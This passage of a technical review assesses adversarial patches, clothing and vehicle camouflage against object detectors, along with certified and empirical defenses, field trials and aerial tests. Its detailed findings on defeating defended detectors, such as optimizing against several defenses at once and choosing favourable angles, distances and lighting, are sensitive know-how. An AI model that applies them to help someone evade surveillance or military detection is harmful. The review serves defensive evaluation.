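Against one fixed patch on YOLOv3, NAPGuard's AP is 18 points higher than ObjectSeeker's. But ObjectSeeker's certified recall covers every patch within the limit. NAPGuard has no such guarantee, and an adaptive attack has already weakened it.

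The two scores also define success differently. In the example above, suppose ObjectSeeker outputs one box around the person's head and chest and another around the legs. Each has an IoU of 0.41 with the person's true box. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 counts the person as missed and both boxes as false alarms, while certified recall counts the person as detected. This probably explains part of ObjectSeeker's lower AP. AP is even harder to interpret for DetectorGuard because it depends on how testers score an image when DetectorGuard issues an alert instead of a box.

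Attack results can be compared with proofs only if both use the same images, confidence threshold, patch limits and definition of a detection. Suppose a test set contains 100 people, 18 of them have certificates, and the best adaptive attack hides 40. In the worst case, the system would still detect between 18 and 60 people. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower one. AP against a fixed patch doesn't narrow this range much, because an informed attacker would choose a different patch.

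### Recent certificates for classifiers

ObjectSeeker's certificates apply to clean test images, so an operator can't use them to decide whether to trust the output for an image that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for image classifiers. Earlier masking methods certify an image if no combination of two masks changes the classifier's label. If a patch makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the mask that covers the patch changes the label back to "stop", and certification fails. These methods can therefore never certify an image in which the patch has changed the classifier's label.

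MRCert can certify such an image because it also tests the image with the suspected patch masked. It looks for one mask after which no combination of three further masks changes the label. If it finds one, it certifies that label, and the certificate holds even if someone adds another patch to the image. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with a patch 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. Among the photographs whose patch had fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE, the leading earlier masking method, certified none. With a patch twice as wide, MRCert certified 24.8%. The stricter test makes ordinary certificates harder to obtain. On clean images, MRCert certified the correct label against the smaller patch size for 57.8%, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE.

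In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) check an existing classifier instead of building a defense around it. They divide the image into fixed groups of pixels and let the attacker change k groups. Within each group, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes may not exceed a limit ε. A solver calculates how far any wrong label's score could rise above the right one's. If no wrong label can score higher than the right one, the classifier is robust for that image.

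Solving this exactly takes too long, because the solver must decide which groups the attacker changes and which of the network's units are active. Nakagawa and colleagues relax the problem by replacing these yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities and limiting the total change over all groups to kε. The relaxed problem includes every attack in the original, plus some impossible ones, so a proof that no attack succeeds in it also holds for the original. Solving it took less than 3% of the time needed when the choice of groups stayed exact. In tests on images of digits with an adversarially trained classifier, the method verified 91% of the images, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods.

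The limit ε makes this certificate less relevant to printed patches than it appears. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning a group of 16 pixels from black to white is a change of √16 = 4, so the proof covers it only if ε is at least 4. A square patch the size of one group can also touch four groups if it lies across their boundaries, and k must then be at least 4.

Both methods certify a single label for the whole image and don't extend to detectors without modification. MRCert's approach would be especially hard to adapt to hiding attacks. A classifier always outputs a label that a certificate can refer to, but a detector outputs nothing for a person the patch has hidden. The operator would need a certificate that a part of the scene without boxes is empty.

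## Field trials with printed patches and clothing

Neither certified defense can handle clothes patterned from head to foot, so defenses against adversarial clothing have to be tested with attacks. In the most informative trial, Zhang and colleagues optimized clothing patterns against defended detectors, had the clothes made, and filmed people wearing them. Other teams have also filmed tests of defended detectors, but they used patterns optimized against undefended detectors, which makes the defenses appear much more effective.

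### Patterns optimized on a rendered body

Zhang and colleagues tested nine defenses on Faster R-CNN and FCOS, including two new ones. Information Distribution Based Defense (IDBD) looks for areas with unpredictable texture and sharp pixel changes. Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy (APE) finds regions with abnormal internal signals and caps the signals there.

The team optimized the texture of a shirt and trousers on a three-dimensional figure, rendered from many angles in front of photographs. Real clothes never sit on a body exactly as they do on the figure, so the team also shifted the texture slightly at random during optimization. In rendered tests, patterns made without these shifts lost more of their effect when the texture was out of place.

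One pattern was optimized against the undefended detector, one against the noise-trained detector, one against the detector with Feature Norm Clip, and a combined pattern against all three at once. The table gives person AP for Faster R-CNN on rendered images. "Random" is an unoptimized control texture.

| Defense | Random | Made for undefended | Made for noise-trained | Made for Feature Norm Clip | Combined |
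|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52 | 0.03 | 4.40 | 1.94 | 0.19 |
| Noise training | 93.72 | 62.65 | 5.97 | 69.12 | 11.08 |
| Feature Norm Clip | 89.05 | 7.59 | 22.30 | 0.91 | 3.71 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) | 89.21 | 0.87 | 7.09 | 4.41 | 1.19 |
| IDBD | 88.31 | 1.72 | 5.05 | 4.20 | 0.76 |
| SAC | 48.46 | 0.43 | 4.67 | 2.23 | 0.60 |
| APE | 88.31 | 0.05 | 4.99 | 2.03 | 0.36 |
| Defensive frame | 73.25 | 1.51 | 8.01 | 6.31 | 1.65 |
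| Jedi | 88.65 | 5.32 | 24.18 | 8.04 | 17.24 |
| NAPGuard | 87.35 | 0.02 | 5.72 | 2.26 | 0.60 |

Only noise training and Feature Norm Clip kept an AP above 7 against the pattern made for the undefended detector. The other seven defenses had already failed, so the team attacked only those two individually. SAC also did badly on the control, probably because it blanked out harmless clothing. On FCOS, where the team again attacked only noise training and Feature Norm Clip individually, no defense kept an AP above 6.74.

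### The same patterns on cloth

The team printed each pattern on fabric and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle about 4 m from the camera. The table gives the ASR in percent on Faster R-CNN, so lower figures mean a better defense.

| Defense | Made for undefended | Made for noise-trained | Made for Feature Norm Clip | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
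| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| Noise training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| Feature Norm Clip | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 |
| Defensive frame | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |

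The paper doesn't state the number of frames, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/128, so each figure probably comes from 128 frames. If so, the noise-trained detector missed the wearer in 7 frames when the clothes were made for the undefended detector and in 98 when they were made for the noise-trained one. The two tests used the same wearers, filming procedure and detector, and differed only in the model used to optimize the pattern. Testing only the first set of clothes would have made noise training look close to a solution.

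The combined clothes hid the wearer from the noise-trained detector in 83 frames, somewhat fewer than the clothes made for that detector alone, but their ASR was above 64% for all nine defenses, including seven that the team had not used in the optimization. Compared with the clothes made for the undefended detector, the combined clothes raised ASR from 28% to 83% against LGS and from 25% to 70% against IDBD. An attacker who doesn't know which defense a camera uses may therefore still beat it by optimizing against a few published ones, so keeping the choice of defense secret offers less protection than the first column suggests.

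These failure rates are best read as lower bounds for the seven defenses that nobody attacked individually. A pattern made for IDBD, for example, might well hide the wearer in more than 70% of frames. The team made only one dedicated set of clothes for each of the other two defenses, noise training and Feature Norm Clip, and a second attempt might have produced a stronger pattern even against these.

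### Defenses that had no effect or made detection worse

SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same ASR as the undefended detector for all four sets of clothes, probably because they detected nothing to remove. Both were trained to recognize compact patches, and a patterned outfit has no edge between patch and clothing. They may instead have masked a few pixels without changing any result, or the software may not have run properly. A buyer would need a log of how often each defense altered the image to tell whether it masked anything at all.

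Other defenses made the attack more successful. When people wore the clothes made for Feature Norm Clip, the detector missed them in 78% of frames with no defense, 99% with Feature Norm Clip and 97% with Jedi. Jedi and LGS also raised the ASR of the clothes made for the noise-trained detector. Filters like these may remove or weaken parts of the image that the detector needs to recognize a person. A supplier's comparison should therefore include the undefended detector's results for every pattern, because without them it is hard to notice that a defense makes detection worse on some patterns.

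### Why rendering is a poor substitute for cloth

Jedi had the highest AP of any defense against the combined pattern in rendered images, but ranked fifth of the nine in filmed footage. Zhang and colleagues attribute its digital result to unrealistic rendering. Jedi searches for unpredictable texture, and a rendered figure may have more of it than real cloth because printing, folds and camera blur remove fine detail.

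Against the clothes made for the undefended detector, the defenses clearly ranked differently on film than in rendered images. LGS and IDBD had average precision (AP) below 2 in rendered images, yet they detected the wearer in about three quarters of filmed frames. Feature Norm Clip had the second-highest AP in rendered images but missed the wearer in 95% of filmed frames. The rendered tests used AP and the filmed tests used attack success rate (ASR), so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

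This weakens Li and colleagues' argument in the PBCAT paper that digital tests are sufficient. They reason that physical attacks are usually weaker, so a defense that works digitally should do even better in the real world. Printing does tend to weaken a pattern's effect on the detector, but it can also make the pattern harder for a find-and-remove defense to recognize. The argument is more convincing for a retrained detector such as PBCAT, which has no separate patch finder to fool. The noise-trained detector's results are also consistent with it. An AP of 5.97 in rendering would suggest an almost complete failure, but on film the detector found the wearer in 23% of frames.

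### Printed patches and the apparent disagreement

The physical test by Zheng and colleagues produced much more favorable results. They printed 30 types of patch, photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 m, from angles between −90° and 90° and at five light levels, and ran each defense on the resulting 540 frames. Defenses that had done well in digital tests generally did well here too. LGS and NAPGuard both removed a printed patch that hid its wearer from the undefended detector. PAD was the main exception, and many other defenses overtook it because it tended to remove people.

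All 30 patches were fixed, so the fair comparison is with the clothes made for the undefended detector. With this kind of attack, LGS worked in both trials, and most of the disagreement about it disappears. Noise training also did well against those clothes, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test it.

NAPGuard removed printed patches but had no effect on any of the adversarial clothes. Some of these clothes were made for the undefended detector and were not designed to evade NAPGuard, so the difference probably comes from the size and shape of the pattern. Clothing also covers most of the body, so even if a defense finds the pattern, the detector has little else by which to recognize the person. In the digital tests, enlarging a patch was enough to defeat Feature Norm Clip.

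The range of angles also makes the patch trial easier. A flat patch turned 60° away from the camera appears half as wide as from the front, and at 90° only its edge is visible. The average over the whole range therefore includes many frames in which the attack is barely visible, whereas the pattern on an outfit is visible from every side. The trials also use different metrics. Zheng and colleagues report AP, which penalizes low-confidence detections less than ASR does.

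Neither trial shows how well the best defenses from the digital benchmark would work against clothing designed to defeat them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test PAD or NutNet, and Zheng and colleagues left clothing to future work. The 30 patches do, however, offer more variety than the four sets of clothes.

### Tests on ready-made adversarial clothes

Two recent defense papers also include physical results, both on videos of clothes that Hu's group had made for earlier attack papers. To test the spectral defense, Zhang, Chang and colleagues took 32 frames from each of six videos per type of clothing, filmed indoors and outdoors with three people in each setting. The clothes were designed to attack an undefended Faster R-CNN. The table compares AP on the 192 frames for each type of clothing with AP on rendered images, for which the team optimized each pattern against the defense.

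| Defense | Repeating texture, filmed | Repeating texture, rendered and adaptive | Camouflage, filmed | Camouflage, rendered and adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.21 | 5.94 | 0.32 |
| SAC | 60.80 | 0.25 | 5.94 | 0.67 |
| LGS | 0.44 | 3.91 | 98.83 | 4.25 |
| Jedi | 80.36 | 2.30 | 92.85 | 0.70 |
| Spectral filter | 85.94 | 15.86 | 18.95 | 4.71 |
| Noise training | 99.01 | 29.08 | 100.00 | 39.59 |
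| Spectral filter and noise training | 100.00 | 70.08 | 100.00 | 54.64 |

In the filmed test, noise training alone scored 99 and 100, so the test could show almost no further benefit from the spectral filter. Under the rendered adaptive attacks, the two defenses differed by 41 points on the repeating texture and 15 on the camouflage. Some of the gap between the filmed and rendered results may come from the move to cloth, since that was not the only change. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, which held the filming conditions constant, changing only the target model raised the ASR against noise training from 5% to 77%.

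Results also depend heavily on the particular clothes. LGS was almost perfect on the camouflage and useless on the repeating texture, while SAC did the reverse. SAC's score on the camouflage again equals the undefended detector's to two decimal places. Because SAC clearly worked on the repeating texture, it is more plausible, at least in this test, that it found nothing on the camouflage than that the software was broken.

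Li and colleagues ran PBCAT on four such videos and report that it detected the wearer in most frames, but they do not give a rate. The clothes in these videos date from 2022 and 2023, before PBCAT or the spectral defense existed, so the footage does not show how either would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues describe this kind of test as weaker but more realistic, presumably because a real attacker may not have the defended model. The combined clothes from the 2025 trial defeated LGS and IDBD without being optimized against either, which casts doubt on that reasoning. A more realistic test of an attacker with limited knowledge would use clothes made against several other defenses rather than against none.

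### Effects of distance, angle and light

The ASR varied widely with viewing angle, which an average over a full turn does not show. With the combined clothes at 4 m, it was above 80% from the front for every defense, including noise training, whose full-turn average was 65%. Most defenses did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because the camera then saw less of the pattern. The full-turn average therefore overstates how well the defenses would work at a guard post, where the camera mostly sees people from the front as they approach. It may be reasonable for a roadside camera, which also sees people from the side as they pass.

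In the patch trial, defenses also did worst within 30° of the front, where Zheng and colleagues found AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

Distance affects the pattern, the defense and the detector at the same time. At 9 m, a patch covers a ninth of the pixels it covers at 3 m, so much of its fine detail disappears. In the patch trial, AP rose from about 60 at the shortest range to 85 at 9 m as the attacks weakened. The combined clothes remained effective at longer distances. Their ASR against the undefended detector averaged 99% over all distances tested when the wearer faced towards or away from the camera.

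Distance affected the defenses differently, so one that performs well at one range may be among the weaker ones at another. In the front and back views, LGS and the defensive frame improved considerably beyond 6 m, while IDBD and Jedi did better at close range. Averaged over all angles, the ASR fell with distance for every defense except noise training and Jedi, but it stayed above 20% for all nine defenses at every distance.

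Zhang and colleagues suspect that noise training did worse at long range because the retrained detector is poor at finding small objects. If so, it would also have missed some of these people in ordinary clothes, but the paper doesn't give control results for each distance, so those misses can't be subtracted.

A newer attack study shows how large this correction can be. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, built camouflage from small tiles and optimized both the tiles and their arrangement. They compared it with Hu's 2023 camouflage and with randomly generated camouflage that has no adversarial content. These are ASRs in percent on rendered images, without any defense:

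| View | Random camouflage | 2023 camouflage | AdvTiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16.8 | 65.2 | 95.9 |
| 6 m | 30.1 | 42.0 | 93.0 |
| 9 m | 32.2 | 29.1 | 60.8 |
| From the front | 24.0 | 49.0 | 98.3 |
| From the side (90°) | 49.3 | 77.0 | 96.1 |
| Vertical angle of 5° | 24.3 | 47.0 | 98.8 |
| Vertical angle of 30° | 16.4 | 15.1 | 88.9 |

At 9 m, the 2023 camouflage did no better than the random pattern, so its 29% is not evidence that the attack worked. The detector also missed the figure in random camouflage in nearly half of the side views. A single control value for a whole trial would be wrong for most of these views, so each distance and angle needs its own. The 2023 camouflage also lost its advantage at a vertical angle of 30°, while AdvTiles kept most of its effect. This difference matters for cameras on masts and drones, which look down on people.

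Wang and colleagues also had the AdvTiles pattern made into clothes. When filmed, the clothes had an ASR above 90% at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. They tested the pattern digitally on ten detectors, but never on a defended one. It is probably a harder test than the clothes in Hu's videos, but its effect on detectors defended with noise training, PBCAT or the spectral defense is unknown.

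Light has received less attention. In the patch trial, attacks became weaker and defenses did better as the light level rose from 1 to 5. Good light gives the detector a clearer view of the person, which may explain part of the change. A trial held only in bright daylight would probably overestimate how well a defense works if it also has to work at dusk. There is little evidence for any particular combination of conditions. If the team divided the 540 frames evenly, each patch had 18, while three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations before any change of angle. The trends are averages over many patches and don't show, for example, how a defense performs at 9 m in poor light.

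## Vehicle camouflage in simulation, on scale models and from the air

In the clothing trials, researchers filmed people from a few meters away, mostly from about eye level. Many military detectors are used to find vehicles, often from a drone. Repainting a real vehicle for every pattern is expensive, so researchers do most of this work in simulators, check some results on model cars, and only occasionally print a patch for a full-size vehicle. The recent vehicle studies described here all tested attacks on undefended detectors, so they provide no direct evidence about defenses, but they are useful for judging how strong vehicle patterns are and how far to trust each kind of test.

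### Identical scenes with and without the pattern

Two photographs of a car, one with a pattern and one without, usually also differ in shadows and camera position. In a simulator, the tester can change only the car's surface, so any change in the detector's output comes from the new surface. The simulator also records the exact bounding box, distance and angle for every image, which a field team would have to measure.

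Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared 23 published attacks on 48 detectors in *PADetBench*, using CARLA, the driving simulator used in the GARD filter test. They rendered 7,200 images for each attack by combining three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations. As controls, they rendered the same scenes with ordinary surfaces and with random noise. They ran more than 8,000 evaluations.

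Their ASR is the relative loss of recall. If a detector finds 90% of ordinary cars and 45% of camouflaged ones, the ASR is 50%. The clothing trials counted every missed person as a success. That method would give 55% for the camouflaged cars, so the two ASRs are not directly comparable.

Averaged over the attacks, recall fell by up to 50% on vehicles, depending on the detector, and by less than 20% on people. ACTIVE, a vehicle camouflage from 2023, had attack success rates above 70%, but some other vehicle attacks never reached 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle patterns work better because their makers optimize them on three-dimensional models, whereas most patterns for people are flat patches. This fits their finding that the most effective pattern on people was the repeating clothing texture by Hu's group rather than a flat patch.

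Most attacks did little to newer detectors such as RTMDet and recent versions of YOLO, but the published attacks target older models, so this doesn't show that the newer detectors are robust. All 48 detectors are undefended, though a supplier could run a defended detector on the same images with little extra work. Like the pedestrian benchmark, this would serve only as a screening test.

### Viewing angle, light and materials

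Camouflage is more effective when the camera looks down on the vehicle. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) optimized a pattern for the whole painted surface of a car. A change to the pattern that helps from one viewpoint can undo a change that helps from another, and their method removes some of these conflicts. They tested the pattern in CARLA with the camera circling the car in steps of 2°. The table gives AP for YOLOv3, the detector they attacked, at a distance of 10 m. FCA is a camouflage from 2022.

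| Camera elevation | Ordinary paint | FCA | ACTIVE | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.57 | 93.37 | 65.19 | 12.53 |
| 10° | 99.56 | 64.09 | 36.46 | 2.24 |
| 30° | 96.24 | 39.78 | 19.34 | 0 |
| 45° | 85.42 | 10.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 45.30 | 3.31 | 0 | 0 |

At ground level, the camera sees the wheels, which are strong evidence of a car and aren't covered by the pattern. From higher up, it sees mostly painted surfaces. FCA was nearly useless at 0° but almost completely effective at 60°, so a roadside test could badly underestimate the risk to a drone.

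Camouflage caused only part of the loss at 60°, since AP was just 45 for an ordinary car. The detector was trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with few cars seen from above. A detector trained on aerial images would probably have a higher AP for ordinary cars, but this test can't show how much camouflage would reduce it. Liang and colleagues also tested at distances of 5 to 15 m, much closer than most surveillance drones fly.

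The pattern also had an advantage because its makers optimized it on CARLA images and then tested it in CARLA. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that such patterns adapt to an artificial world, because the usual simulations simplify lighting and ignore how a painted surface reflects light. A glossy roof can reflect the sky so strongly that the printed colors hardly show in the image. Real cameras also add noise, blur and compression.

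R-PGA tries to make the simulation more realistic by building the scene from photographs. It represents the car as many small, semi-transparent ellipsoids and stores the surface's color, roughness and metallic quality separately from the light falling on it. The attacker can then render the same car under different light during optimization. The method also concentrates on the conditions in which the pattern works worst, instead of optimizing only for average performance. In simulation, average AP over six detectors was 6.8 with the complete method and 12.6 without the separation of surface and light. Lower AP means a stronger attack, so modeling light more realistically evidently helps the attacker.

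Even R-PGA was much less effective on DINO and GLIP, two large, more recent models that had not been used to create the attack. In simulation, it reduced AP from 52.5 to 2.3 on YOLOv3, but only from 89.9 to 74.2 on DINO and from 93.9 to 67.5 on GLIP. These were transfer attacks, so an attacker with a copy of DINO or GLIP could probably reduce AP further.

### Scale models

A model car lets testers use real ink, light and cameras without painting a vehicle. The length of an object in an image, in pixels, is

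L_px = f · L / d

where L is its real length, d its distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. Dividing both L and d by 24 leaves the result unchanged, so a 1:24 model at 50 cm looks as large as the full-size car at 12 m.

Lou and colleagues printed six camouflage patterns on stickers for a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern from all sides, at elevations of 30° and 60°. The camera was 20 to 50 cm away, which corresponds to 4.8 to 12 m for the real car. The table gives AP for YOLOv3 without any defense. GCAC is the pattern by Liang and colleagues.

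| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.91 | 91.34 | 91.69 | 91.31 |
| DTA | 78.72 | 80.35 | 90.74 | 83.27 |
| GRAC | 61.44 | 45.02 | 81.63 | 62.70 |
| GCAC | 63.54 | 23.45 | 81.51 | 56.17 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.11 | 22.12 | 45.34 | 34.52 |
| ACTIVE | 34.66 | 24.25 | 39.58 | 32.83 |
| R-PGA | 30.34 | 18.49 | 36.37 | 28.40 |

All six patterns were weakest in low light, and for some the difference was large. GCAC was among the strongest in normal light, but in low light the detector found the car almost as reliably as without camouflage. In the trial of printed patches on people, however, attacks became weaker as the light increased. These two results don't establish a general rule about whether darkness helps the attacker, so it is safest to test across the whole range of light in which the detector will operate.

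The simulator also ranked the attacks differently. ACTIVE was second of these six on the model car, but fifth or sixth against YOLOv3 in simulation. The exact rank is uncertain because two of the paper's tables list some of the same scores under different methods. A test team that used a simulator to choose one pattern for printing could therefore discard one of the best.

Both teams found camouflage weaker on scale models than in simulation. R-PGA left YOLOv3 with 31% of its normal AP on the scale model and 4% in simulation. Printing doesn't account for the whole difference, because the simulated images also covered more angles, longer distances and worse weather. The two teams share several members, so their findings are not fully independent. Neither team included a defended detector in these comparisons.

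Scaling preserves an object's size in the image, but Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, point out that it doesn't reproduce a real vehicle's surface finish, the air between the vehicle and the camera, or the movement of the aircraft. Some vision models may also fail to recognize a toy. In the paper's photographs of undecorated die-cast vehicles, a detector found the vehicle in 23 of 24 frames, but a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, outlined it well enough for a test in only 5 of 24, compared with 71% of simulated images. A team using scale models therefore needs to check that its vision models recognize the undecorated vehicle before it prints anything.

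### Printed patches on cars seen from above

Researchers have disagreed about how well adversarial patches work against aerial detectors. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the patches that den Hollander and colleagues used in 2020 to hide vehicles from an aerial detector became less effective as the camera moved further away. In 2022, Lian's group published a benchmark of aerial patches, and Du and colleagues put printed patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack worked from overhead. Hartnett and colleagues also tested printed patches on overhead detectors that year, but concluded that such attacks are much harder than earlier experiments suggested and that the real threat may be lower.

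Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare three placements: a patch on the roof, strips on three sides of the car, and strips on two sides. The detector is YOLOv3, further trained on overhead images of cars and without a defense. Its mAP was 56.22 on clean images. In the digital tests, they compared optimized patterns with random ones:

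| Placement | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimized | Loss of objectness, random | Loss of objectness, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 29.06% | 72.59% |
| Three sides | 27.28 | 7.46 | 20.65% | 85.51% |
| Two sides | 39.65 | 10.85 | 15.66% | 67.43% |

The random roof patch alone lowered mAP by 36 points, and optimizing the patch lowered it by only another 14. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimized pattern rather than to covering part of the car, which is true of the objectness scores but not of mAP for the roof patch. Almost anything on a car's roof seems to disturb this detector.

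The choice of score also affects their conclusion about simulated weather. They optimized some patches with simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light, and concluded that this weakened the attack because objectness usually fell less. But mAP was lower with these patches in all six comparisons, which means the patches hid more cars or caused more false boxes. A tester who can choose the score after seeing the results could therefore conclude that weather training either weakened or strengthened the attack.

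The paper reports its physical results as the average objectness of a car with the printed patch divided by its average objectness without one. The images were taken from a building about 40 m high beside a street and from a drone about 60 m above a car park. With the roof patch, the ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.343 in the street and from 0.208 to 0.746 in the car park. With strips around the car, the ratio in the street was 0.429 for one car and 0.748 for another.

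In the digital tests, the roof patch reduced objectness to about 27% of its original level, so it lost little or no effectiveness when printed and used in the street. The strips reduced objectness to 15% digitally but were much weaker in practice. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The gap between digital and physical attacks therefore depends on where the patch is, although Shrestha and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the gap is large.

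The ratios don't measure how many cars the detector missed. At a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.95 would be missed at a ratio of 0.343, because its score would drop to 0.33, but it would still be detected at a ratio of 0.746, with a score of 0.71. The paper gives no results for a printed random patch, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from just covering the roof. The footage has more than 7,000 frames but only three cars, so the frame count makes the results look more certain than they are.

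It is also unclear whether these measurements are new. The text describes filming three cars, but the caption of the physical results cites the 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. Until the origin of the data is known, it would be unwise to count the two papers as separate confirmations that aerial patches work.

### Decals limited to colors a printer can produce

The usual printability penalty compares a pattern with a fixed list of colors, which may not match the printer in use. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it, and limited the optimizer to the colors the printer had produced. The printed colors were on average 46% less saturated than the requested ones, and the typical error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible.

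Altitude also limits how much detail a pattern can carry. The study simulates a decal 2 m wide on a vehicle's roof or cargo bed. At a ground resolution of 5.6 cm per pixel, the decal is 36 pixels wide in the image, although the digital pattern is 256 points wide. About seven points in each direction merge into one pixel, so finer detail is lost before the image reaches the detector. The optimizer therefore worked with a blurred version of the pattern.

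The team compared two decals that shared all 17 recorded settings and differed only in their permitted colors. One used the measured inks and the other an evenly spaced set of colors that ignored the printer. The test set has 2,534 simulated images of three vehicles from altitudes of 19 to 63 m. The ASR counts only vehicles that the detector found without a decal. As a control, the team used an unoptimized decal of the same size. These are the ASRs in percent, with no defense in place:

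| Detector | Unoptimized decal | Evenly spaced colors | Measured inks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (white-box) | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

Optimizing the decal never added more than 2.6 points. For FCOS with measured inks, it added only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the apparent success came simply from having a decal on the vehicle. An unoptimized decal also degraded these detectors far less than a random patch degraded Woo and Lee's detector. The difference between the two studies may therefore be due as much to the detectors as to the attacks.

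Aerial detectors may still be vulnerable to printed decals. In the same study, the first decal optimized against one segmentation model with white-box access did only 0.2 percentage points better than the control. The researchers found that the optimization had not converged, and they raised the difference to 5.6 points by changing the objective and the method for choosing the pattern's inks. They report no similar fix for the attacks on detectors. They also optimized the decal against a segmentation model and RetinaNet together, and a pattern made only for RetinaNet might work better.

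The attack was also weaker because one decal had to work on every vehicle, at every altitude and in every position. Using the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the team chose 24 images taken from almost directly overhead and optimized a separate printable decal for each. All 24 attacks succeeded, compared with 42% for the general-purpose decal. An attacker can't prepare a new decal for every video frame, but someone protecting a single vehicle at a known site might get a success rate closer to 100% than to 42%.

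The attack on the same segmentation model was much less successful at higher altitudes. With the camera almost directly overhead, the ASR was 69% at 19 to 30 m, 18% at 30 to 40 m and less than 4% above 50 m. It also fell to zero when the camera was more than 60° from vertical, because a roof decal looks very narrow from the side. The detectors showed no clear trend, probably because the attack had little effect on them at any angle.

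Over three repetitions, limiting the attack to the measured inks made it clearly stronger on three of six ordinary segmentation models but weaker on FCOS and YOLOv8n. Further tests ruled out the team's first explanation, that duller colors survive imaging better. Three random palettes matched in number of colors, lightness and saturation had ASRs of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% on SegFormer-B0. The hues the printer can produce evidently matter, though nobody has explained why. Resisting one printed pattern is therefore weak evidence that a detector resists printed patterns in general, even if the printer was good.

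For the physical test, the team put the measured-ink decal on two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without in each pair. In 21 pairs, the camera distance corresponded to an altitude within the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in all 21, so the attack succeeded in none of them. An attack with a true success rate p fails 21 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^21, which is 5% when p is 0.133. This gives the stated upper bound of 13.3% on the success rate at 95% confidence.

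That bound is above RetinaNet's 5.1% ASR in simulation, so it doesn't show that printing weakened the decal. The bound may also be too low, because the calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent even though they came from seven camera positions. If pairs from the same position always gave the same result, the test would amount to seven trials and the bound would be about 35%. The only success in the session was at a simulated altitude below 19 m, outside the range covered by the bound. Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors, and their test used a cargo bed viewed from almost directly above.

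### Defended aerial detectors and thermal cameras

None of these five papers reports an attack on a defended aerial detector, so they don't show how such a detector would fare against a printed pattern designed to beat it. The closest evidence comes from digital tests, in which Liu and colleagues attacked Segment and Complete adaptively on overhead images and the GARD evaluators attacked image filters in CARLA.

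The pedestrian results can't fill this gap. The simulated aerial images have a median ground resolution of 7.5 cm per pixel, so a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 60 by 24 pixels, and a patch 1 m wide is only about 13 pixels across. NAPGuard often missed small patches in high-resolution street scenes, and noise training seemed to do worse on people at long range. Both defenses may therefore do much worse on drone images than their scores on large, close figures suggest.

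Other differences could help either the attacker or the defender. Altitude removes fine detail, which weakens some attacks but also removes the sharp changes that Local Gradient Smoothing searches for. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that their blurred decals may be harder for that defense to find, though they haven't tested this. A vehicle is rigid, so its pattern doesn't fold like cloth and the attacker can predict its appearance more accurately. Full-body clothing and full-vehicle paint both leave few clean pixels for the detector, but a car's wheels can still reveal it from the side, though usually not from above. No simple correction turns an ASR for clothing into one for a vehicle.

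Evidence about people seen from above is also limited. PADetBench used two camera elevations and mostly flat patches. In AdvTiles' rendered tests, the new camouflage still worked from 30° above and the older one by Hu's group did not, so weak results with one military-style pattern don't rule out a stronger pattern. But a rendered person a few meters away is a poor substitute for a person filmed by a drone at operating height.

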